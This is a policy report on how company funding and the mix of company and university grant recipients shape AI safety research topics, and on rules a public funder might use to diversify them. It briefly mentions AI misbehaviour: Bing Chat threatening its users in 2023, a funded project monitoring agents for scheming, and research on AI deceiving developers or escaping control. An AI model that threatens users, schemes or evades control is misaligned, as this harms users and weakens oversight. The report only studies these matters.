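Company funding may also help applicants a second time, when reviewers look at their records. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers with funding from large technology companies received more citations and were more insular. A reviewer who relies on citations will therefore favour the researchers these companies chose to fund, whether or not the companies simply fund good researchers, much like the public funder in Holman and Bruner's model. The Alignment Project limits this effect a little by asking for no more than five earlier research outputs. This prevents a laboratory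 with 50 papers from overwhelming reviewers with numbers, though it can still submit its best five.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites an earlier study in which a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. A public funder that wanted to ignore industry-paid output would therefore find it hard to separate researchers with company money from those without it. But money that goes to nearly everyone can't favour one method much, unless some people receive far more than others.

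### Is there an answer that AI companies want?

Drug companies wanted researchers to conclude that their drugs worked, but AI safety research has no single conclusion that a company would want. The closest is probably that a particular model is safe enough to release. A company might prefer testers whose methods find fewer dangers, and industrial selection could then work much as it did with the heart drugs. But the company also has reason to find serious faults before its customers do, and may gain a reputation for caution by publishing them. For other research, such as work on how a model represents ideas internally, it is harder to say what answer a company would want.

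Companies can also gain from unbiased research. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) discusses Coca-Cola's funding of research on exercise and obesity. The research drew attention away from sugary drinks, though critics did not say it was wrong. Suppose a town has 100 cases of a disease, each with one cause, and people blame a company's product for 90 of them. If a sound study traces 30 cases to something else, the product can have caused at most 70. Similarly, an AI company could fund good research on how criminals misuse its models and leave others to study the effects of its own design choices.

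This explanation fits some AI safety research better than the rest. Research on whether AI systems might deceive their developers or escape their control is about the dangers of the companies' products, so it hardly distracts from them. It could still draw attention away from other harms, such as medical errors or dependence on chatbots. But the field's main donors set out to prevent catastrophes, so this emphasis would probably exist without company funding, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

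The models also assume that industry's preferred method is misleading. In the example with 20 researchers, the arithmetic would be the same if that method were the best one available. Industry money would then help a good method spread, and a public funder that ignored industry-paid work would slow its spread. Industry's preferred method could quite possibly be the best one in AI safety, because people inside companies can study AI models and data that outsiders never see. A method's popularity among company-funded researchers is therefore not evidence against it.

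A trial settled the dispute about heart drugs by counting deaths, which everyone agreed mattered. AI safety researchers rarely have such a clear measure, but a public funder could create one by commissioning models with hidden faults and asking teams with different methods to find them. The organisers of DARPA's software competition planted faults in a similar way. If the methods that companies favour found the most faults, that would be a good reason for their popularity. If they found no more than other methods but had still spread faster, industrial selection would be a more likely explanation, although the funder would first have to rule out that they spread because they cost less.

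## What companies and universities study when they work on AI safety

The mix of recipients affects a programme's topics only if companies and universities would choose different ones. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared what five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while the universities did more work on bias. Neither group published much about high-risk uses of AI such as medicine, and the gap between them on that topic was less than two percentage points.

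### Sorting 9,439 papers

Strauss and colleagues began with 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from five companies and six universities. The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, which they searched for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic, so they took those from the company's website. They also added more OpenAI papers from OpenAI's website.

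To find the safety papers, they searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", which roughly halved the set. An OpenAI language model then rejected about two-thirds of the rest, leaving 1,178 papers on safety or reliability. A model also sorted each paper into one of eight categories, again using only the title and abstract.

Many AI papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among the institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. By this count, safety made up a slightly larger share of the companies' papers (about a sixth of 1,527) than of the universities' (about an eighth of 3,578).

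### Alignment, testing and bias

The companies' safety papers are mostly about alignment and testing, and the number of papers on each has risen quickly. The companies have published much less on policy, the effects of models in use, and the safety of AI agents.

Universities lead in research on bias, which looks for unjustified differences in how a model treats people of different races, incomes or languages. These differences matter a lot when a model helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Strauss and colleagues write at one point that only academic researchers now pay attention to bias. That is probably too strong, because their chart gives no number for categories where an institution has fewer than ten papers, and elsewhere they say only that bias is far more prominent in academic work.

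How much the companies appear to focus on the period before release also depends partly on how papers were labeled. Strauss and colleagues defined alignment as pre-deployment research, and several papers on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users, were placed in that category or in others. One of these papers traced flattery to training on people's ratings, because people sometimes prefer a well-written, agreeable answer to a correct one. That finding concerns both training and use, but each paper could have only one category.

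Universities' tests of models do not seem much closer to real use than companies' tests. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to estimate what share of the testing papers dealt substantially with AI after its release, for example by observing real users. The estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%, with apparently little difference between universities and companies. These figures are rough, since both language models left many papers unclassified, but they suggest that if a funder moved a testing grant from a company to a university, most of the testing would still take place in a laboratory.

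### High-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words related to eight high-risk subjects. They found matches in 67 company papers (4.4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6.1% of the universities' output). The table gives their counts and the rates per 1,000 papers calculated from those counts.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers | Share classed as safety research |
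|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 55% |
| Influence on users' behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 28% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 94% |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. Universities may study medicine more partly because they have medical schools and teaching hospitals. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their output as universities did to accuracy, which covers coding errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These errors annoy paying customers, so commercial interest seems to favour a subject that matters when models are used. The two groups gave about the same small share of their work to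 persuasion, flattery and other influences on behaviour, and Strauss and colleagues found no paper in either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

If each fractional count were a separate paper, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 60 tries. Sorting errors are a bigger worry, because 26 more company papers would have closed the gap. The search terms for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients might not count. Only about two-fifths of the papers in the table were safety research. Most of the finance papers were not, and could have been about topics such as predicting share prices.

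A gap like this has little effect under the formula introduced at the start of the report. If companies' share of a programme rose from 20% to 60%, and each group kept to these proportions, the share of work on high-risk uses would fall by 0.4 × 1.7, or about 0.7 percentage points. Even replacing every company with a university would add less than two points, so a funder that wants much more research on medical errors or misinformation would have to ask for it.

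### Newer counts

More recent studies cover more papers, but they compare AI safety with AI ethics instead of companies with universities. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. About 94% of the 2,182 safety papers relied on automated metrics, which don't require studying people.

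Universities must also rely on automated metrics in most of their safety papers. Even if they wrote only 30% of all the safety papers, including every one that did not use such metrics, 80% of their papers would still have used them.

Silva and Oduro also found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. They acknowledge that their definitions partly explain this contrast. They told the language models to classify discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics, and misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk as safety.

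Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and measured homophily, the tendency of researchers to connect with others like themselves, at 83.1%. Many universities employ people from both fields, so a funder's choice between two departments of one university could affect the topics studied more than its choice between that university and a company.

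How much the mix of recipients matters also depends on how a programme defines safety. Strauss and colleagues count research on bias as safety research, while Silva and Oduro's definitions put most of it under ethics. A programme that uses the narrower definition leaves out most research on bias, the subject on which universities differ most from companies, so the mix of recipients will matter less.

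### Companies' own money and public money

These counts don't show what a company would study with a public grant. Companies fund most of their own papers, and they may ask a government to fund the work they would not pay for themselves. Newton's Tree, the one company that leads a Systemic AI Safety Grant, is studying language models in clinical work, a subject the five large companies published little about. Most companies that win safety grants are also far smaller than those five and may have different interests.

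Published papers leave out research that companies keep private. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a press report that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. Companies may be especially reluctant to publish work on harm to users, since people suing them could use it in court. If so, the 4.4% understates how much of this work they do.

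At least two things could explain why the published agendas are so similar. Companies and universities may find the same problems interesting or easy to study. Or universities may have adopted the companies' priorities because they depend on companies for models, data, money and jobs. In both cases, moving grants from companies to universities would change the topics very little. But in the second case, a funder could change them by making universities less dependent on companies.

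### Access to models and data

Anyone with a modest budget can test a downloadable model. Studying how people use a commercial chatbot is much harder, because the company holds the conversation records, safety incident reports and internal test results. Outside researchers mostly work from incidents reported in the press and small collections of public conversations. Strauss and colleagues add that when companies give academics more access, they usually restrict what the academics can use and require approval before publication.

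Companies' own tools do not cover everything either. Anthropic's Clio analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. At the time of the study, it covered people who used Anthropic's app but not businesses that had built products on its models.

In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an early AI web search assistant, sometimes became aggressive and even threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticizes Microsoft for fixing the faults without ever publishing a report on the technical and management decisions behind them. University researchers could collect the strange conversations but not find out why they had happened.

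Lack of data can therefore push independent researchers towards pre-deployment work even if no company pays them. Time has a similar effect. A benchmark can be ready in a few months, but one researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies update models too often for studies with human participants to keep up. Another thought that a study in real workplaces might take ten times as long and be smaller.

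Interviewees from industry and non-profits told Bo and colleagues that a lack of formal ethics review made it hard for them to do risky research with people. Universities have ethics boards but seldom have the users or data needed for such studies, so companies and universities can't easily do them alone. Yet Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers with authors from both.

Governments can negotiate better access. The UK AI Security Institute tells job applicants that it has priority access to the leading models. This access helps with testing, but it does not show how millions of people are using the models.

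### The cost of computing

Doing AI research the way the companies do is also becoming expensive. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. The average Alignment Project grant, about £450,000, is worth almost exactly the same at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own gift to the project, so it would cover one researcher's AI use for a year but no salary.

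The heaviest users at OpenAI used up to $23,000 of AI a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). At that rate, the grant would last 26 working days. These figures will soon be out of date, because OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

The comparison probably makes outsiders look worse off than they are. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers have little reason to economise. Much of their work presumably goes into making models more capable, which a safety team doesn't need to do. The economists and mathematicians in the Alignment Project can do a lot with a whiteboard and an ordinary subscription. But an outside team that needs as much AI as OpenAI's researchers use has to pay list prices, unless a company gives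 it credits or a public body provides the computing power.

A small budget also affects which questions a team studies. Researchers who can afford only a few large experiments tend to choose theory or tests on small models, and leave questions about the largest models to the companies that own them. Donated credits help, but they come from the same companies and usually work only on the donor's models or servers.

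### Papers that companies pay for

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and colleagues used the acknowledgements in almost 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences to measure direct company funding. Companies helped to fund 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies helped to fund an average of 10% of papers, public and non-profit bodies funded 51%, and the rest named no funder.

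About 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. The company-funded papers also tended to cite one another, but the preference was only about 2%.

Despite its title, the study counts businesses of any size as company funders. Its figures are minimums, because authors do not always acknowledge help, and early access to a model may never appear as funding. The data end in 2022 and omit NeurIPS, which published more papers than any other conference in Silva and Oduro's count. Still, if companies directly funded only a tenth of the papers, their money alone is unlikely to have determined what everyone else studied.

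Publishing may give companies more influence than funding does. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, against 22 for the universities'. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. After adjusting for topic, they found that company papers still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%. Citations don't measure whether other researchers changed their plans as a result, but a student looking for a topic is more likely to have read these papers than the average university paper.

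### Evidence from food, drugs and tobacco

The evidence that company money affects research topics is clearer in older industries. *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (University of Sydney, 2018) describes a review of 36 studies on this question, led by Alice Fabbri. Nineteen of the studies compared topics and found that industry favoured research on things that a company could sell. Food companies, for example, tended to fund more research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, than on whole diets.

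Seven more studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These companies planned research agendas that supported their political positions and protected them from lawsuits, and promoted them through conferences and committees. This is the strongest evidence in the review because it shows what the companies intended. The other ten studies asked researchers about their experience. Those with industry funding tended to move towards applied work, but researchers' opinions on industry's role largely depended on whether they had industry funding.

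Some of this evidence is thin, including one widely cited figure. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of the projects in a study of food industry funding concerned physical inactivity, and only 10% concerned highly processed food. But according to the University of Sydney, only two funders, Coca-Cola and a research centre belonging to the chocolate maker Mars, had published enough detail for such a study. The percentages may be different for the rest of the industry.

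*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that other researchers have found no significant distortion of academic agendas, and it criticises the methods on both sides. Surveyed scientists may not notice what has influenced them, and most studies look only at people with direct ties to a company. If a company's priorities have also spread to scientists without such ties, a study comparing the two groups will find little difference. The gap between AI companies and universities could be small for the same reason.

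These studies mostly concern companies that choose what to fund with their own money, so they are more relevant to co-funders of AI safety research than to companies that receive public grants.

### The AI Safety Fund

AI companies have set up a research fund of their own. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. In late 2023 they joined four philanthropic donors to create a fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, which Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes. The four were Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. (The McGovern Foundation also helped to pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues, which is highly critical of AI companies.)

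The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, originally ran the fund and made the first grants in April 2024. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum, an association of the corporate donors, took over. As a result, the donors are now closer to the people who choose the recipients. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

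The Frontier Model Forum announced the second group of recipients after the handover, in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. But applications had closed in January 2025, so Meridian may well have done much of the selection. The fund received over 100 proposals and gave 11 recipients a total of more than $5 million, an average of more than $450,000 each.

| Recipient | Subject of the project |
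|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitoring AI agents for signs of scheming without looking inside the model |
| California Institute of Technology | Using AI to detect proteins that mimic biological threats |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Overseeing networks of many AI agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated attacks that test models for biological risks |
| FAR.AI | Measuring the gap between models' safety and attackers' abilities |
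| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Morgan State University | How well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI |
| Nemesys Insights | How much AI could help people attack industrial control systems |
| SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks from AI agents that can operate a computer |
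| University of Toronto | How punishment regulates groups of AI agents |

Four of the 11 recipients are universities, and at least two, Faculty AI and Nemesys Insights, are companies. They all work on much the same subjects, because the fund's calls asked for research on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. None of the projects is about bias, medical errors or dependence on chatbots, though two use human participants to compare people working with and without AI.

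The subjects resemble those in the companies' own safety policies. Silva and Oduro note that these policies mostly concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and that few cover discrimination (Nvidia's and Cohere's do). Company money may therefore have led universities to work on the companies' priorities. But Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences also care about catastrophic risks, and would probably have chosen similar subjects without the companies. The fund is also small, with a total budget about a quarter the size of the Alignment Project's first round.

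### OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project

Three of the forum's founders, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, also co-fund the British government's Alignment Project. Google is not a co-funder, but the project refers applicants to Google DeepMind's list of research problems. The project has supported a good deal of economics and mathematics, while the companies' own fund has mostly paid for tests of dangerous abilities. This suggests that whoever writes the call for proposals influences the topics more than whoever adds money to it.

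OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its gift of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) does not influence which projects are selected, and that the money pays for additional projects that reviewers had already vetted. The timing of the gift supports this for the first round.

A donor can still have influence without choosing any projects. Officials may want the donor to give again, and future applicants may guess at what it would like. The statement cannot rule this out, and OpenAI might not know if it happened. The project has not yet held a second round to compare with the first.

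OpenAI also hopes that independent researchers will work on theory that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. The Alignment Project was already funding similar work, so OpenAI may have chosen the fund because it liked the agenda and had no need to change it.

### Jobs and reputations

Researchers often move between universities and companies. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions went into industry. A doctoral student who hopes to work in industry has a good reason to choose a topic that AI companies care about, and may do so years before applying for a public grant. The topic would look like the student's free choice in a comparison of funded topics.

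People also move from companies to funders. The UK AI Security Institute has hired over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees know which problems the companies have already solved and where to look for problems the companies would rather not discuss. They may also keep their former employer's view of which problems are important. This matters because the institute's staff judge the first stage of applications to the Alignment Project.

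Some academics work for companies while keeping their university posts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* looks at an article by 17 researchers who called for AI policy to rest on strong evidence. Five of them, including a vice-president at Meta and founders of several AI start-ups, had business ties that the article did not mention. The publisher later added a note that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them. Sorting papers into "university" and "company" by listed affiliation will miss ties like these.

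The companies' reputation may matter as much as the jobs they offer. A policy manager at a non-profit told Bo and colleagues that people trust what AI companies report because they assume the companies have the best scientists. Another interviewee thought that some people in AI safety look down on traditional academic research.

Universities have also influenced companies. Strauss and colleagues trace the companies' interest in alignment partly to philosophers and independent writers who worried about human extinction, and to academic centres at Oxford and Berkeley. Companies adopted those ideas and then published far more on them than the originators could. A university that now studies whether AI systems might deceive their developers may be following the companies, or both may be drawing on the same older books.

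### What companies see first

Companies can fairly reply that their priorities reflect better information. OpenAI argues that laboratories like its own are uniquely placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. It also says that releasing models gradually reveals problems early. A university cannot study a fault in a model that nobody outside the company has used. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who distrust much of the industry's research, agree that companies are often best placed to notice harm from their own products.

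Companies publish some safety research that outsiders could not have done without the companies' records or permission. Anthropic has described how criminals used its model Claude for recruitment fraud, writing malicious software and running networks of fake social media accounts. Microsoft researchers have described what they learned from attacking 100 AI products to find their weaknesses.

But a company that sees a problem first may keep quiet about it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Exxon accurately forecast global warming from the late 1970s, and that asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung disease in their workers. Neither Exxon nor the asbestos companies told the public. More recently, four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children in virtual reality. Meta replied that any deletions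 would have been to protect children's privacy.

A company can also choose a method that makes harm harder to find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare studies of Facebook that used different standards. When Meta's own researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted any result that chance would produce less than 10% of the time. Meta's joint project with academics on the 2020 election applied a stricter standard. It found that people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. Chance would produce such a result about 1.5% of the time, but that figure rose to 7.6% after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested, so they did not count the result as significant.

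The adjustment was good practice, and the example does not prove that anyone acted in bad faith. But by the looser standard, the same data would have shown that Facebook affected how people voted. Someone who counted papers by topic would put both studies under the effects of social media and miss this difference.

OpenAI accepts that companies have no special advantage in many useful kinds of research, and wants independent researchers to concentrate on theory and unusual ideas. Under this division of labour, companies study the newest models and universities study the foundations. This leaves nobody clearly responsible for studying medical errors or dependence on chatbots, where companies have the data and universities have the clinicians and ethics boards.

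## How to mix recipients, and what each method costs

Even a funder that names the topics it wants may prefer a mix of recipients, because they bring different skills, data and methods. It can encourage a mix at every step of an award, but few of the available rules have been properly tested, and applicants can get around most of them.

### Before the call

A funder can limit the share of its advisory-group seats held by organisations likely to apply for its money. The effect depends on the size of the limit and which organisations it covers. In 2007 a quarter of the experts on the EU's Security Advisory Group had ties to the industry's main lobby group, so a limit of one quarter would have changed nothing. After 2010 it would have removed two of the seven experts with such ties. A limit covering only companies would have missed the research institutes TNO and Fraunhofer, which had seats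 and won more money than any company.

Excluding every likely applicant from the group that writes a funding call would stop applicants from using their place in it to steer the call toward their own interests, but the group would lose most of the people who understand the technology. A funder could instead ask applicants for written advice, publish it, and let people with nothing to gain decide which suggestions to include. Anyone could then check whether the applicant that proposed a topic later won funding for it.

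Conflict-of-interest rules can skew a group's membership if they recognise only one kind of interest. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA grants from its advisory committees, but not scientists with industry money. Courts later overturned the policy. According to E&E News' *EPA advisers got oil funding for studies against car rule*, at least two of Pruitt's appointees to the agency's Science Advisory Board had received industry funding for research that supported weaker emissions rules for cars. Another appointee, who headed the committee on clean air, had written talking points for the American Petroleum Institute. Their research may have been sound, but a rule aimed only at public grants removes university scientists from a committee while allowing industry-funded scientists to stay.

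### Reserved shares

SBIR, the small-business programme behind the Air Force awards, is also the best-known example of a reserved share. The Congressional Research Service puts its fiscal 2022 awards at $4.4 billion across all agencies.

The programme reliably gets money to small firms, but not necessarily to new ones, because a firm can stay under the 500-employee limit and keep applying for decades. The money also comes out of budgets that universities compete for, so universities have historically opposed a larger share for the programme, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization*.

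Firms can come to depend on a reserved share. When the programme lapsed for six months from October 2025, small defence firms were "running on fumes", according to Erin Neal, a consultant who works with them. Many could not switch to other funding because it required more mature technology, and their products had no civilian market. An AI safety fund that reserved money for start-ups might create similarly dependent firms, since few customers pay for alignment research. The fund would also have to check who owned each start-up, or a large AI company could collect the money through a small one it controlled.

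### Mixed teams

Horizon Europe normally requires a project to include at least three organisations from three countries. This rule mixes nationalities more than types of recipient, because three companies could qualify. Some of its calls for security research proposals also require police forces or other users to take part.

STTR, a sister programme of SBIR, is stricter. It requires a non-profit research institution, usually a university or federal laboratory, to carry out 30% of the research under each award. The largest agencies reserve 0.45% of their outside research money for the programme, which came to $662 million in 2022. Fixing a share of the work makes it harder for a company to add a university to its application just for show, but the company can still keep the more interesting research for itself.

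Mixed teams take time to organise, and the leader's obligations can end up binding the other members, as happened to the universities that DARPA placed under large suppliers. A funder that wants independent work from a mixed team should let the university lead or give each partner its own agreement.

### Open and specified topics

The Air Force aims to spend 80% of its small-business research budget on open topics and 20% on specified ones, according to Howell and colleagues. By the end of 2022, seven of the 11 agencies in the small-business programme had open topics, and Congress had told every part of the Defense Department to offer them.

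In fiscal year 2024, the agencies split $4.4 billion almost equally between the two kinds, according to GAO's *Small Business Research Programs*. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, could not say which kind did more to bring products to market, because firms had filed the required reports for less than half of their earlier awards and officials did not trust the data without further checks. The Air Force study is the main evidence that open topics work better, but it covers only small firms funded by one military service.

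Howell and colleagues expect open calls to work best for technologies with many uses outside the funder's own field. For AI safety, this suggests using open calls for tools that developers or hospitals would want anyway, and specified calls for questions that only a public body is likely to care about. Applicants can get around a specified call by redescribing their existing work to match it. Reviewers can catch some of this by asking what the team would do differently if it won.

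### Caps and places for newcomers

The new US limits on small firms' proposals could have a severe or mild effect, depending on how agencies apply them. Neal told Zhang that a yearly limit "would be the death of some of these companies", because they usually submit seven or eight proposals to win one or two. But agencies can set the limit per topic instead, and senior defence officials have indicated that they will. Neal considers a per-topic limit consistent with the current system, so the new rule may change little at the defence department, which has the most repeat winners.

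CSIS's *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation* cites government figures showing that only 22 firms won 50 or more Phase 2 awards between 2011 and 2020, less than 1% of all the firms that won one. Opponents of caps often argue that there are few such firms, but this understates their importance. Together they must have won at least 1,100 awards, which would be worth more than $900 million at the Air Force's average of about $830,000 each. The $75 million lifetime cap that Congress rejected would have been fairly mild, since a firm would need about 90 awards of that size to reach it.

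A funder also needs to choose carefully whom a cap applies to. A cap on whole universities could stop one Oxford group from applying because another had won, and a firm could get around a cap on companies by splitting in two. Capping the lead researcher's awards avoids both problems, although a group can still get around the cap by naming a different lead on its next application.

Reserving places for newcomers addresses the same problem more directly. Congress dropped a proposal for one-time awards that would have brought in more companies. It did create awards of up to $30 million for promising technologies, but only for firms that have already won a Phase 2 award. The law that limits applications therefore also gives past winners a new advantage.

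The Health Effects Institute, a Boston non-profit that studies air pollution, has an award for new investigators, which was supporting six studies at the end of 2025 on subjects including postpartum depression and the gut bacteria of young children. Such awards can bring in new people without new methods, because most rules would count a former student of a leading laboratory as a newcomer.

### Partial lotteries

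In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, may accept a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. The British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council have used lotteries for some of their grants. Supporters argue that reviewers can recognise a poor proposal but struggle to rank the decent ones, and may rely on an applicant's reputation when they try.

The Alignment Project's panel scored 101 shortlisted proposals, and the fund supported 60. If it had accepted the top 30, rejected the bottom 21, and drawn the other 30 grants by lottery from the 50 in between, luck would have replaced reputation for half of the grants. But if universities had submitted 80% of the proposals in the draw, they would have won about 80% of those grants, because a lottery reproduces the mix of the pool. The lottery also wouldn't have affected the first stage, where most of the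 selection took place.

A lottery would also let funders test whether the grants had redirected anyone's research, which may be its more important benefit. The 30 winners and 20 losers would differ only by chance, so funders could compare their later work to see the grants' effect. With so few teams, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points, but four rounds of the same size would reduce it to 14. The main way to cheat is to submit several versions of one idea, so each team should get only one entry.

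### Discounting work that companies paid for

In Holman and Bruner's model, public grants did much less harm when the funder ignored industry-funded output. In practice, a funder would first have to know which papers industry had paid for. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than 1,000 people on Meta's research blog who had received funding or fellowships from the company, but found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged money from Meta. A thousand funded researchers would normally publish far more papers than that.

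Some authors named a company as their funder and then declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think most of these authors do not consider such ties important. They suggest that journals share a database of competing interests, and that authors declare past funding and special access to data as well as current grants.

Ignoring company-funded papers entirely would be unfair to a young researcher whose best paper needed a company's data. A milder rule would let reviewers judge the quality of these papers but not reward applicants for having many of them. That would remove some of the advantage without discarding their findings.

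### Computing power, data and the right to publish

Public computing power lets a team run large experiments without asking a company for credits. Britain has built a supercomputer for AI research, Isambard-AI, in Bristol. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024, though companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donated part of what it offers. A public machine can run any downloadable model, but it can run a developer's private models only if the developer agrees. It also needs support staff, because without them the large groups that already employ good engineers will benefit most.

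Research on how people use chatbots depends less on computing power than on companies' records. Experience with social media suggests that a general promise of access is not worth much. Researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing project with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. They had already produced several papers when someone discovered that the data omitted nearly half of the users with identified political preferences.

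In a more recent project, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenage users, but the laboratories may not ask what content the teenagers saw. Meta had studied that question internally and found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

A company can also change its product while researchers are studying it. During the 2020 election study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without disclosing them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to putting filters on factories only while someone is measuring the pollution.

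They recommend secure facilities like those that hold US census data, with an independent board to decide who may use them. The EU's Digital Services Act is a first step towards compulsory access to the data of large online platforms, though it is too early to know how well it will work. A research funder has no such power over companies, but it can make access a condition of its grants. This is a reason to fund some companies, because a company that takes no public money can refuse.

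Grant agreements can also protect the right to publish. A company may reasonably ask for a few weeks to remove private information or a dangerous security flaw, but it should not be able to veto a paper or see the results before deciding whether to continue. Some journals will accept a study before anyone knows its results, but this helps only if the company has not already analysed the data privately. Strict terms will make some companies decline, and the funder must then accept weaker terms or go without their data.

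### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute takes money from an industry and its regulator and lets neither choose the research. Greenbaum (2022), who was the institute's president, gives an insider's account of how it began in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. In 1977 the US Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test how their emissions affected health. The companies and the EPA distrusted each other, and both produced research to defend their positions. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for a better arrangement, and the institute opened in 1980.

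The EPA and the main industry sponsors must both accept the members of the institute's board. The board appoints two committees without consulting the EPA or the industry sponsors. One chooses studies through open competition, and the other reviews every result. The sponsors can comment on a research plan that the institute renews every five years, but they don't select or oversee studies. The institute publishes all results with a commentary by the review committee, and never takes a position on policy. The Alignment Project's co-funders have more say than the institute's sponsors do.

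The institute had produced nearly 400 studies and reviews by 2022. Its hardest test came in the late 1990s, after researchers at Harvard and the American Cancer Society had linked fine particles in the air to early death. According to Inside Climate News, groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries tried to discredit this research. The EPA, industry and Congress asked for a reanalysis. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* describes how Daniel Krewski's team first checked a sample of the original records and recalculated the results, then tried other statistical models.

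The team found a programming error that had left about 1% of the follow-up time out of the Harvard study. After correcting it, they still reproduced almost all of the original results, including a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Car makers were paying part of the institute's costs and had little to gain from this result, so it is good evidence that the car makers did not control the findings. It is weaker evidence about their influence on the choice of topics, because everyone involved had asked for this study.

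An opinion column, Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science*, complained that the institute reported three years after the EPA had finalised its new limits on particles. It put much of the blame on the EPA, which had at first resisted handing over the data, and noted that the EPA helps fund the institute. The institute was also slow at the start. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review, found that the institute had completed four projects and had 49 under way. A three-year delay would be worse in AI, because the model under study would probably be obsolete by then.

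Careful administration is also expensive. The Health Effects Institute's main research programme spent $4.8 million on studies in the year to June 2025, according to the accounts in its *HEI Annual Report 2025*, and another $3.7 million on planning, selecting, managing, reviewing and publishing them. That is 77 cents for every dollar of research, or 32 cents if publication and communication are excluded.

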